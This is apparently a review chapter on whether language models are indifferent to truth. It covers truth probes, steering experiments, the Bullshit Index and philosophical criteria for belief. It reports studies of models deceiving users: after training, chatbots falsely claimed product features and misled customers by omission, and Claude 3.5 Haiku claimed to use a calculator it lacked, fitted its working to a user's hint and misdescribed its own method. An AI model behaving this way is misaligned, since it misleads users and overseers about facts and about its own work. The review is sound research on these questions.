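Marks and Tegmark explain why a direction found by logistic regression can classify statements well but steer a model poorly. Logistic regression tends to find a direction that avoids interference from other features, which may not be the direction along which truth varies.

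For example, suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature, formality, moves them along (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) is unaffected by formality, because 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so it can classify statements perfectly however formal they are. But a push along (1, −1) changes both features, because it equals a push of 2 along the truth direction and −1 along the formality direction. If true and false statements are equally formal on average, formality cancels out of the difference between their mean activations. That difference then points along (1, 0), and a push along it changes only truth.

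Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a different way in which fitting can go wrong. They studied linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as a year instead of a true-or-false label. Ordinary regression picks whatever weights give the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights. If one breaks the activations down into directions that vary independently of one another, the weight on each direction is:

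weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and ordinary regression sets λ to zero. The formula shows the danger of "quiet" directions, along which activations hardly vary. For example, a direction that the model uses might have a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1, while a quiet direction that it doesn't use might have a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could be due to chance.

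| Direction | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Quiet and unused | 10 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With one, it points almost entirely along the other.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They replaced one person's activation value along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With an unpenalised probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as without intervention. A probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained specifically to change the output.

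The unpenalised probe did badly on new names, so testing it on held-out data would have revealed the problem. Such a test would not have revealed it in a second experiment, in which Emneby and colleagues used a small transformer trained on sequences of symbols from an artificial process with three hidden states. Even on held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe read the probabilities of the three states from the activations much better than the penalised one, but steering along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

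Neither experiment concerns truth, and the theory does not cover logistic regression, which most truth probes use. The theory may still help explain the results for Llama 2. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a true-or-false label, this gives exactly the difference-of-means direction, which had the largest effects in most of Marks and Tegmark's comparisons and in Li and colleagues' experiment.

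But the difference of means does not always steer better than logistic regression. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that it steered better for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but worse for sycophancy. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. An intervention may therefore fail because of the method or layer chosen.

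### The Minerva-7B experiment

This problem affects a recent experiment that seems to show that a model does not use a truth signal. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied Minerva-7B, a chatbot developed for Italian and English. They took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways. In one, the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France". The model went along with the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. In the other four, the prompt asserted the falsehood and asked for the truth, and the model was wrong about one to four facts, depending on the version.

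The model made 29 errors in total. In 25 of them, the correct word, such as "England", was still among the ten words most strongly represented in the activations of the later layers, according to a method that translates activations into words. Davide and Collovà call these cases suppressed. They then removed various directions from layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again:

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored | Answers changed |
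|---|---|---|
| The false word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| A random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| The true word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| The linear probe's direction | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

The researchers fitted the probe on 640 prompts about other facts, and it distinguished prompts with true premises from prompts with false ones with up to 77% accuracy. They conclude that the probe detects real information that the model does not use when it produces the falsehood.

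The contrast between 0 and 11 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where the researchers removed its direction. By those layers, the model may already have used the information or moved it elsewhere.

The successful intervention instead removed the direction of the particular false word, such as "France", which makes that word harder for the model to produce. This shows that blocking a wrong answer can bring back the right one, but it doesn't identify a truth signal that works better than the probe's.

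A further problem is that removing the probe's direction may remove the information that a premise is false, and with it a reason to correct the premise. We would therefore not expect removal to restore the truth, even in a model that relies on the signal. A better test would be to remove the direction around layer 10 on the 96 prompts where Minerva resisted the falsehood, and see whether the model starts to accept the false premises. On the 25 suppressed cases, researchers could instead strengthen the signal and see whether the model starts to correct the false premises.

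In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that removing a truth direction did change a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then removed the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues had described. This changed 18% of the answers, compared with less than 1% for random controls. They also broke the activations down into 16,384 features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6% of the answers. Removing features to which both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive changed 12%, although it altered the activations less.

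Removing these shared features made the model less inclined to say "True" without making it more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". The model had initially answered "True" far more often, but its "True" answers were also more likely to change, with 12% of them changing compared with 4% of its "False" answers.

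### From artificial changes to ordinary use

Even a large and specific effect may not carry over to ordinary use, because the intervention may produce activations that never occur naturally, and later layers may respond to them unusually. Inference-time intervention shifted each selected head by 15 standard deviations. Marks and Tegmark scaled their directions to the natural gap between true and false statements, but they added them at several layers, so the total shift could exceed that gap.

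Swaps between matched statements would be a better test. Researchers could take "Chicago is in Canada" and "Toronto is in Canada" and exchange only the part of the activation that lies along the truth direction, at its natural size. They would then exchange everything except that part. Suppose the results looked like this:

| What the researchers swap into the Chicago statement | Probability of "TRUE" |
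|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The whole activation | 90% |
| Only the truth component | 70% |
| Everything except the truth component | 30% |

The truth component would then account for 60 of the 80 percentage points between the two statements, or three quarters of the difference. If it accounted for only a few points, the model would mostly rely on something else, even if large pushes along the direction could reverse its answers. This test would also help with the directions Ying and colleagues found, whose effects under steering depended on how general they were.

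### Judging a statement and making one

In most of these experiments, the prompt asks the model to label a statement that somebody else wrote, but the charge of bullshit concerns what a model asserts of its own accord. A model might be able to check a claim when asked and still never check the claims it makes. Minerva-7B readily corrects a falsehood when asked for the truth, but not when asked about something else, which suggests that the difference matters in practice.

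Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, measured how much better a probe can detect correct answers after a model is asked to judge them. They had models answer questions from tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, then asked whether each answer was correct. At the end of the answer, before the models had received this second question, a probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. After the second question, the AUROC rose to 0.81, with increases in all 14 combinations of model and test. Some information about correctness is therefore present when a model finishes an answer, but part of what the probe detects appears only after someone asks for a judgement.

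Steering along the probe's direction also changed the models' verdicts. One unit of steering multiplied the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 11. When the models answered with letters, steering shifted them towards "correct" when A meant "correct", and in all but one case when B did, so the direction does more than favour a particular word. Random directions had essentially no effect. But these experiments changed only the verdict that followed the question, and did not test whether the earlier, weaker signal affects what a model says when nobody asks for a verdict.

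To test whether a model uses its truth signal to monitor its own assertions, researchers could have it write a short article from a prompt that doesn't mention accuracy. Each time the model completes a factual claim, they would replace the truth component of its activation with one from a similar claim with the opposite truth value, then let it continue. If the model does use the signal this way, it should correct or qualify true claims more often after the swap, and false ones less often. Swaps along random directions should not have this effect.

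A similar test could examine how the model chooses what to claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered unfinished sentences and changed the probability of the correct ending, but they wrote the sentences themselves and did not use swaps of natural size. Researchers could stop the model just before the decisive word of a sentence it is writing, such as the name of a country, and remove the truth component there. If false endings became more common while the grammar and topic stayed the same, this would show that the truth component helps determine what the model asserts in ordinary use.

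## Comparing internal signals with what models assert

To find out how often a model's ordinary answers agree with its internal signals, researchers record both without steering the model and look at where they differ. Steering experiments don't show how often the two agree.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Several early studies found that probes were more accurate than the models' answers at judging statements, and some researchers compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations. They gave factual questions with two possible answers to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021 without chat training. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the estimate of a linear probe on its last layer. For "Is Sting a police officer?", the model favoured "yes" and the probe favoured "no".

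They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give the wrong answer a probability of 95%, while the probe gives the right one 55%. The probe then counts as correct, although it hardly takes a side.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
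- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe each do better on different questions. The probe comes out ahead overall if it has the larger group.

They used three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions | GPT2-XL's answers | Probe of GPT2-XL | GPT-J's answers | Probe of GPT-J | GPT-J's answers and probe combined |
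|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. The last column supports this, because a weighted average of the two beats the probe alone, so the model's answers must add some information.

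"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The models' answers there were hardly better than guessing, so the models may just have failed at the task. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format for each set of questions and think a better format would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

The probes also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them on labelled examples from the same set of questions, while the models got only the question. After further training on such examples, GPT2-XL answered more accurately than the original model's probe, by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was still more accurate by 1.7 points.

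Confabulation is the closest of the three kinds to Frankfurtian bullshit, because the output is confident while the internal signal is inconclusive. But the researchers only measured the probabilities that the models assigned to two fixed answers, so even an overconfident output was not an assertion.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four Mistral and Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters answer in their own words. They fitted probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The results depended heavily on which token they probed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is the end of "Hartford", not the end of the sentence.

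These are the AUROC figures for the chat version of Mistral-7B on trivia questions, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and mathematics problems:

| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

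A probe might predict errors only by detecting that a question is hard, without any information about which answer is right. That would explain why it does fairly well before the model has generated any of its answer. Orgad and colleagues' next experiment rules this out as a full explanation. They sampled 30 responses to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest. Difficulty cannot guide that selection, because all 30 responses answer the same question.

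Choosing by probe improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model usually answered correctly, but it was 30 to 40 percentage points in some other groups. These included questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, and questions where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. Such groups had more room for improvement because the researchers defined them by how often the model failed. Even so, the activations contained information about the right answer that the model's usual choice did not reflect.

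Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently give a wrong one. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth.

The activation at the end of "Hartford" exists only once the model has written "Hartford", so it can't affect the choice of that word, although the model could still correct itself in the next sentence. This timing suggests that a wrong answer needn't mean the model was hiding the right one. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a name but recognise it as soon as someone says it, and a person who guesses wrong in this state isn't hiding the right name.

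The signal is also less general than the word "know" suggests. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure computed from the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues compare what a chatbot tells a customer with what it answers when someone asks it directly. Their main test, Marketplace, is a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. The chatbot's prompt lists the features of three products. The customer can see only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the prompt lists the cheapest product as having the feature, lists it as lacking the feature, or doesn't specify.

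To measure belief, the researchers ask the model whether the product has the feature and offer two numbered options, yes and no. The probability the model gives to "yes" is its belief, p. To measure the claim, they use a language model to judge what the chatbot told the customer.

The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √[q(1 − q)]

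Here μ₁ is the average belief for the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for the others, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a seller has four vacuum cleaners, A to D, and believes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 that they are quiet. The standard deviation of these beliefs is 0.304. The index then depends on which ones the seller calls quiet:

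| Seller | Calls quiet | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | A and B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Consistent liar | C and D | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Exaggerator | A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Coin-tosser | A and D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation confirms that a consistent liar scores exactly as low as a truth-teller.

A high index can come from selective lying as well as from indifference. A seller who tells the truth about A and C but lies about B and D also calls A and D quiet, and so gets an index of 1 despite having considered the truth every time. A seller who calls all four quiet without considering the truth may be the clearest bullshitter, but has no index because μ₀ can't be computed.

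Liang and colleagues applied the index to Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. It rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The claims themselves changed dramatically. The table shows how often the chatbot told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the product list says | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after |
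|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last two rows roughly correspond to Frankfurt's distinction. A chatbot that claims the product has the feature when the list doesn't mention it resembles the rental agent who has never been on the street at night. If the list shows that the product lacks the feature, the same claim looks more like a lie. Training made both kinds of claim far more common, and the increase was larger where the list didn't mention the feature. In Llama-3-8b, training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 in that case and by about 16 where the product lacked the feature.

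The training made the models much less sensitive to the truth, but not completely insensitive. After training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature 98% of the time when the product had it and 68% of the time when it didn't. A chatbot that ignored the list would have made the claim equally often in both cases. The association between the list and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

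The index also misses what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which is misleading people by saying only true things and leaving out what matters. A seller who palters asserts nothing he disbelieves, so his index can be close to zero. By their judge model's count, paltering became much more common in the shop after training, and the estimated harm of a paltering response to customers' choices rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale.

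A second test set, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as a financial adviser promoting a risky fund. GPT-4o-mini had an index of 0.952 on this set, and GPT-4o had 0.987. Liang and colleagues report correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 for these models, which would give indices of only 0.52 and 0.87. All six pairs of figures in that comparison fit the formula if the decimal point in each correlation is moved one place to the left, so the correct values for these two models are probably −0.048 and −0.013.

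Even with this correction, the near-maximal scores are hard to interpret. This analysis used only scenarios in which the prompt contained bad news about the product, and checked whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model believes the bad news in almost every case, its beliefs barely vary, so a correlation with them is not very informative. An assistant that disclosed 90% of the bad news and forgot the rest at random would also have an index near 1. The shop scenarios avoid this problem because the truth varies.

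### Answer probabilities as a measure of belief

The index compares two outputs of the same model, one to a customer and one to a researcher, so it works on commercial models whose activations are not public and needs no labelled statements. The quantity it measures is also certain to affect at least one answer, whereas a probe may detect something that the model never uses.

However, whatever distorts a model's claims can also distort its reports of what it believes. Training that rewards pleasing answers could also make the model say "yes" to the researcher. The question about the shop always lists "yes" first and has no option for cases where the product list doesn't settle the answer. In those cases, the probability may reflect mostly a tendency to choose the first option. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

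Orgad and colleagues found that such answers can reveal much less than the activations contain. On pronouns and mathematics, asking Mistral-7B whether its answer was true worked no better than guessing, while a probe reached 0.92. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-J's answer probabilities were badly calibrated on two of their three sets of questions, while a probe's were well calibrated.

A noisy measure of belief raises the index even for an honest speaker. If the noise is unrelated to the claims, then:

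measured r = actual r × √reliability

Reliability is the share of variation in the measured beliefs that comes from the actual beliefs. With a reliability of one half, the truth-teller's correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.70, and the index rises from 0.01 to 0.30, about as large an increase as Liang and colleagues found after training. If the training made the models' answers to the belief question much less reliable, the index could have risen without any change in how the models treat customers.

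In this case there is independent evidence that it didn't happen that way. The researchers wrote the product lists, so they could see without measuring belief that the claims followed the lists less closely. That is enough to establish that the claims became less sensitive to the truth. The further conclusion, that the models kept accurate beliefs and stopped reporting them, does depend on the belief measure. Researchers could test it by fitting a probe on the product lists and recomputing the index with the probe's estimates as p.

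### Three calculations in one model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at individual answers, which averages over thousands of answers do not show. Haiku is a small commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. They replaced part of the model's computation with components that are easier to interpret, called features, and mapped which features strengthen or weaken which others. They then tested these maps by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

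In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The map showed that it found the square root of 64 and used the result, as its written working implied.

Another problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the map. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, "making up an answer without regard for the truth".

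In a third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by five, but the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" or for division by five moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's working changed to match it. The same kind of hint did not affect the square root, which the model calculated correctly every time.

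Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit because it produces all of its text in the same way. The model does produce all of its text by predicting the next word, but its internal computation differed in these cases. It reached one number by arithmetic that leads to the right answer, another apparently by guessing, and a third by fitting its working to what the user had said. If bullshit depends on how a speaker arrives at a statement, the same model may be bullshitting in one answer and not in another.

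The claim about the calculator also fits Frankfurt's other description of the bullshitter, as someone who misrepresents what he is up to. A milder example is the model's account of how it added 36 and 59. It reliably computed the correct answer, 95, along two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and another that worked out that it ends in 5. When asked how it did this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process.

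The evidence that the model invented an answer is weaker than the evidence that it calculated one. A map can show that a calculation took place, but if no calculation appears, the method may only have missed it. The researchers estimate that their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes. They also note that the model might have favoured certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. The number would then be an informed guess, though the model's claim to have used a calculator would still be false.

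### How often models guess

Lindsey and colleagues also traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. In conversations, features associated with "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, whose name is unfamiliar, it replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially strengthened the familiarity features, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

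This mechanism responds to familiarity, which usually but not always accompanies knowledge. The model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a well-known paper that he did not write. When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiarity features, the model declined to name a paper. The error seems to have come from an existing safeguard that failed. But these interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

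Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In the autumn of 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test.

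A model that guesses at a higher rate can still make fewer false statements. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and guesses on 60% of the other 35, it gives 21 wrong answers. A model that gets 30 right and guesses on 40% of the other 70 gives 28.

The rate does show that a model's tendency to guess is partly separate from how much it knows. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. The changes between the two models therefore mostly affected what they do when they lack the answer.

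Such a rate can't show whether a model is indifferent to truth, because it contains no information about the model's internal state. A wrong answer may be a guess or a mistake that the model's internal signals support. A low rate is also ambiguous, since a model that refused every question would score 0% without distinguishing truth from falsehood. Suppose two models have a rate of 50%. One declines exactly those questions on which a probe gives its answer a low probability of being true, and its errors are answers to which the probe gives a high probability. The other declines at random. Only the first model's refusals depend on its internal signal, and researchers would have to record that signal for every question the models answered or declined to discover this.

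## Whether a truth direction amounts to a belief

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a vacuum cleaner is quiet, while a probe of its activations classifies that statement as false. The chatbot has contradicted its own belief, as a liar does, if the signal the probe detects is a belief, but not if the signal is only a by-product of processing text. The distinction matters because Hicks, Humphries and Slater allow that a system with beliefs might be mistaken or lying instead of bullshitting.

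Belief is one of several attitudes that a system can have to the same content. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that a system could believe "Australians are unsuccessful", pursue it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument, with very different results. Evidence of belief must therefore show both that a model has states whose content can be true or false and that it treats this content as true.

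Chalmers also distinguishes active beliefs from inactive ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the inactive beliefs would be in the weights and the active ones, which he calls judgments, in the activations. A truth direction is a pattern in activations, so it is at most a sign of what a model judges while processing a particular text.

### What makes a state a representation

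Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

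Harding wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, so they must be able to be wrong. Carrying information is not enough, since smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. An activation is incorrect in this sense if it leads later layers to process the input as if the input had a property it lacks.

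Levinstein and Herrmann's example of an uncle whose stock tips are reliably wrong shows why carrying information is not enough for belief. His tips carry valuable information, since anyone who does the opposite will make money. But when he recommends a share, he believes it will rise. His belief depends on how he uses his own state of mind, not on what an observer could work out from it.

A probe can classify statements accurately even when the model gets them wrong. Suppose one number in a model's activations is positive for 90% of false statements about chemical elements and for only 10% of true ones, and the later layers treat a positive number as a sign of truth. A probe trained on correct labels will learn to classify statements with a positive number as false, and it will be right 90% of the time. The model believes the opposite of what the probe reports, so it is wrong 90% of the time.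 Researchers could discover this by raising the number and checking whether the model becomes more inclined to treat the statement as true.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for truth, because a system that can mark statements as true or false can always mark one wrongly. The dispute therefore matters little for truth directions. Harding herself describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a full definition.

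### Four criteria for belief

With people, economists can measure beliefs by paying for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who gives a statement a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is c, the payment they should expect is:

expected payment = c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²) = 1 − c + c² − (x − c)²

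Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero when x equals c, so the person expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 and 70 cents for reporting 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein note that this method fails for language models, which cannot receive money and might not care about it. They propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is belief-like, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

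| Criterion | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Compare a probe's output with settled facts that the training text covers well |
| Coherence | The state obeys logic and probability, and does not depend on wording | Compare a statement with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements |
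| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | Fit a probe on cities and apply it, unchanged, to numbers and plants |
| Use | The model uses the state in the way a believer would | Alter the state and check whether the model's practical advice gets worse |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs and a model trained only on falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but it is much harder to say what a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better than merely reasonable ones. Once researchers have a method that works on settled facts, they can use it to look for false beliefs.

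Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer must give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to one. For two statements A and B, the probability of both being true must satisfy:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

A coherent probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" 0.8 must give the two sentences joined by "and" a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Reversing their order must not change that probability. Coherence alone cannot identify belief, for the same reason that Burns and colleagues' label-free method was not guaranteed to find truth.

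Requiring uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model might track truth with a different code for each subject. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation for researchers to find. The domain-specific directions that Ying and colleagues found would count against uniformity on present methods, but they would not show that the model lacks beliefs about each domain.

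Use is the hardest criterion to test, because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. Having more true beliefs helps a speaker whether it aims to inform people or deceive them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest checking whether altering the representation makes a model less competent at its task, whatever that task is. In one illustration, a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends the newspaper instead, it was using that representation as a belief. This test is more demanding than Marks and Tegmark's, in which steering changed whether a model labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE".

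### Testing language models against the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They fitted linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads. The results were particularly encouraging for the attention heads.

Large models did well on accuracy. Their activations varied strongly with the truth of statements, which is consistent with most of the probing literature and the least surprising of the four results.

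Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, but the use criterion also requires the change to be the one that a change of belief would produce. Li and colleagues' intervention also changed behaviour reliably, though part of the effect may have been greater caution.

Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They measured it partly with calibrated probes, whose probabilities match how often statements are true, and partly by testing probes across datasets. A moderate result could mean that the models' beliefs conflict with one another. It could also come from the probes, since a noisy probe will give a statement and its negation probabilities that don't add up to one even if the model is perfectly coherent.

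On uniformity, probes trained on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. Probes trained more narrowly often fail to transfer, so this consistency depends in good part on the choice of training data. A direction fitted on many subjects might also be a compromise between several narrower ones, as Ying and colleagues suspected of their general direction. The best evidence for uniformity would come from testing probes on subjects absent from their training data.

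Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. Philosophers who think belief requires something more, such as consciousness or sensory contact with the world, could reject this conclusion without disputing any of the results.

Studies of models' answers also suggest that coherence is the weak point. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which any first choice was acceptable, so a model could lose points only by failing to stick to its choice. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way made more logical errors. If accuracy grows with size and consistency does not, a model can become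 better informed without gaining a more unified view of the world.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives stronger evidence that models use their internal representations of truth. It studied when models spontaneously take back a wrong answer they have just given. They rarely did so, even when they could recognise the mistake when asked about it in a separate conversation. The researchers fitted a probe for correctness on unrelated data and applied it while the models were answering. Models took an answer back only when the probe classified it as incorrect, and steering them towards "incorrect" made them do so more often. Here the signal affects what a model says next when nobody has asked it for a verdict, which most of the steering experiments did not test.

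### Whether models represent propositions at all

A belief must have a content, which philosophers call a proposition. "It is raining" and "il pleut" express the same proposition. The philosopher Jakub Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* (2026) that current language models have nothing that plays this role. In his view, they represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only whole propositions can be true or false. He thinks that a system that cannot represent propositions cannot represent truth, and that this is the main reason models hallucinate.

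Mácha requires a proposition to be a separate unit that:

1. has a definite value, such as true, false or a probability
2. can be located and changed independently of other units
3. is connected, through training or design, to a checkable state of affairs or a reliable substitute for one

Probing results count against him on the first requirement. At least for simple statements, the activations at the end of a sentence differ depending on whether the whole sentence is true. No single token in "Lima is in Peru" is true or false, so a linear probe could not detect the sentence's truth in a model that only represented tokens separately.

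Mácha's best evidence concerns the second requirement. He cites De Cao and colleagues, who corrected a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". The model then became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. The facts in the model's weights are evidently entangled in a way that ordinary human beliefs are not, since a person who learns the capital of Namibia does not become less sure of Russia's.

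But this is evidence about weights. Marks and Tegmark changed the activations for one statement during one run, and the model changed its label for that statement, but its stored facts did not change. In Chalmers's terms, a model's active judgments may be easy to change one at a time even if the stored beliefs behind them are not. Entanglement also doesn't show that the propositions are missing. Mácha accepts that models represent simple propositions, spread over a vast number of vectors, and that probing studies have found directions associated with truth. He objects that no single vector corresponds to each proposition. This may be a good reason to build models differently, but requiring such a correspondence is a demanding standard for belief, and human brains might not meet it either.

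The evidence on the third requirement is mixed. Pre-training connects a model to facts only through text, and in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer, the "true" attribute was simply the most frequent one. Post-training that rewards correct sums connects a model to facts more closely, but only in subjects where answers can be checked automatically.

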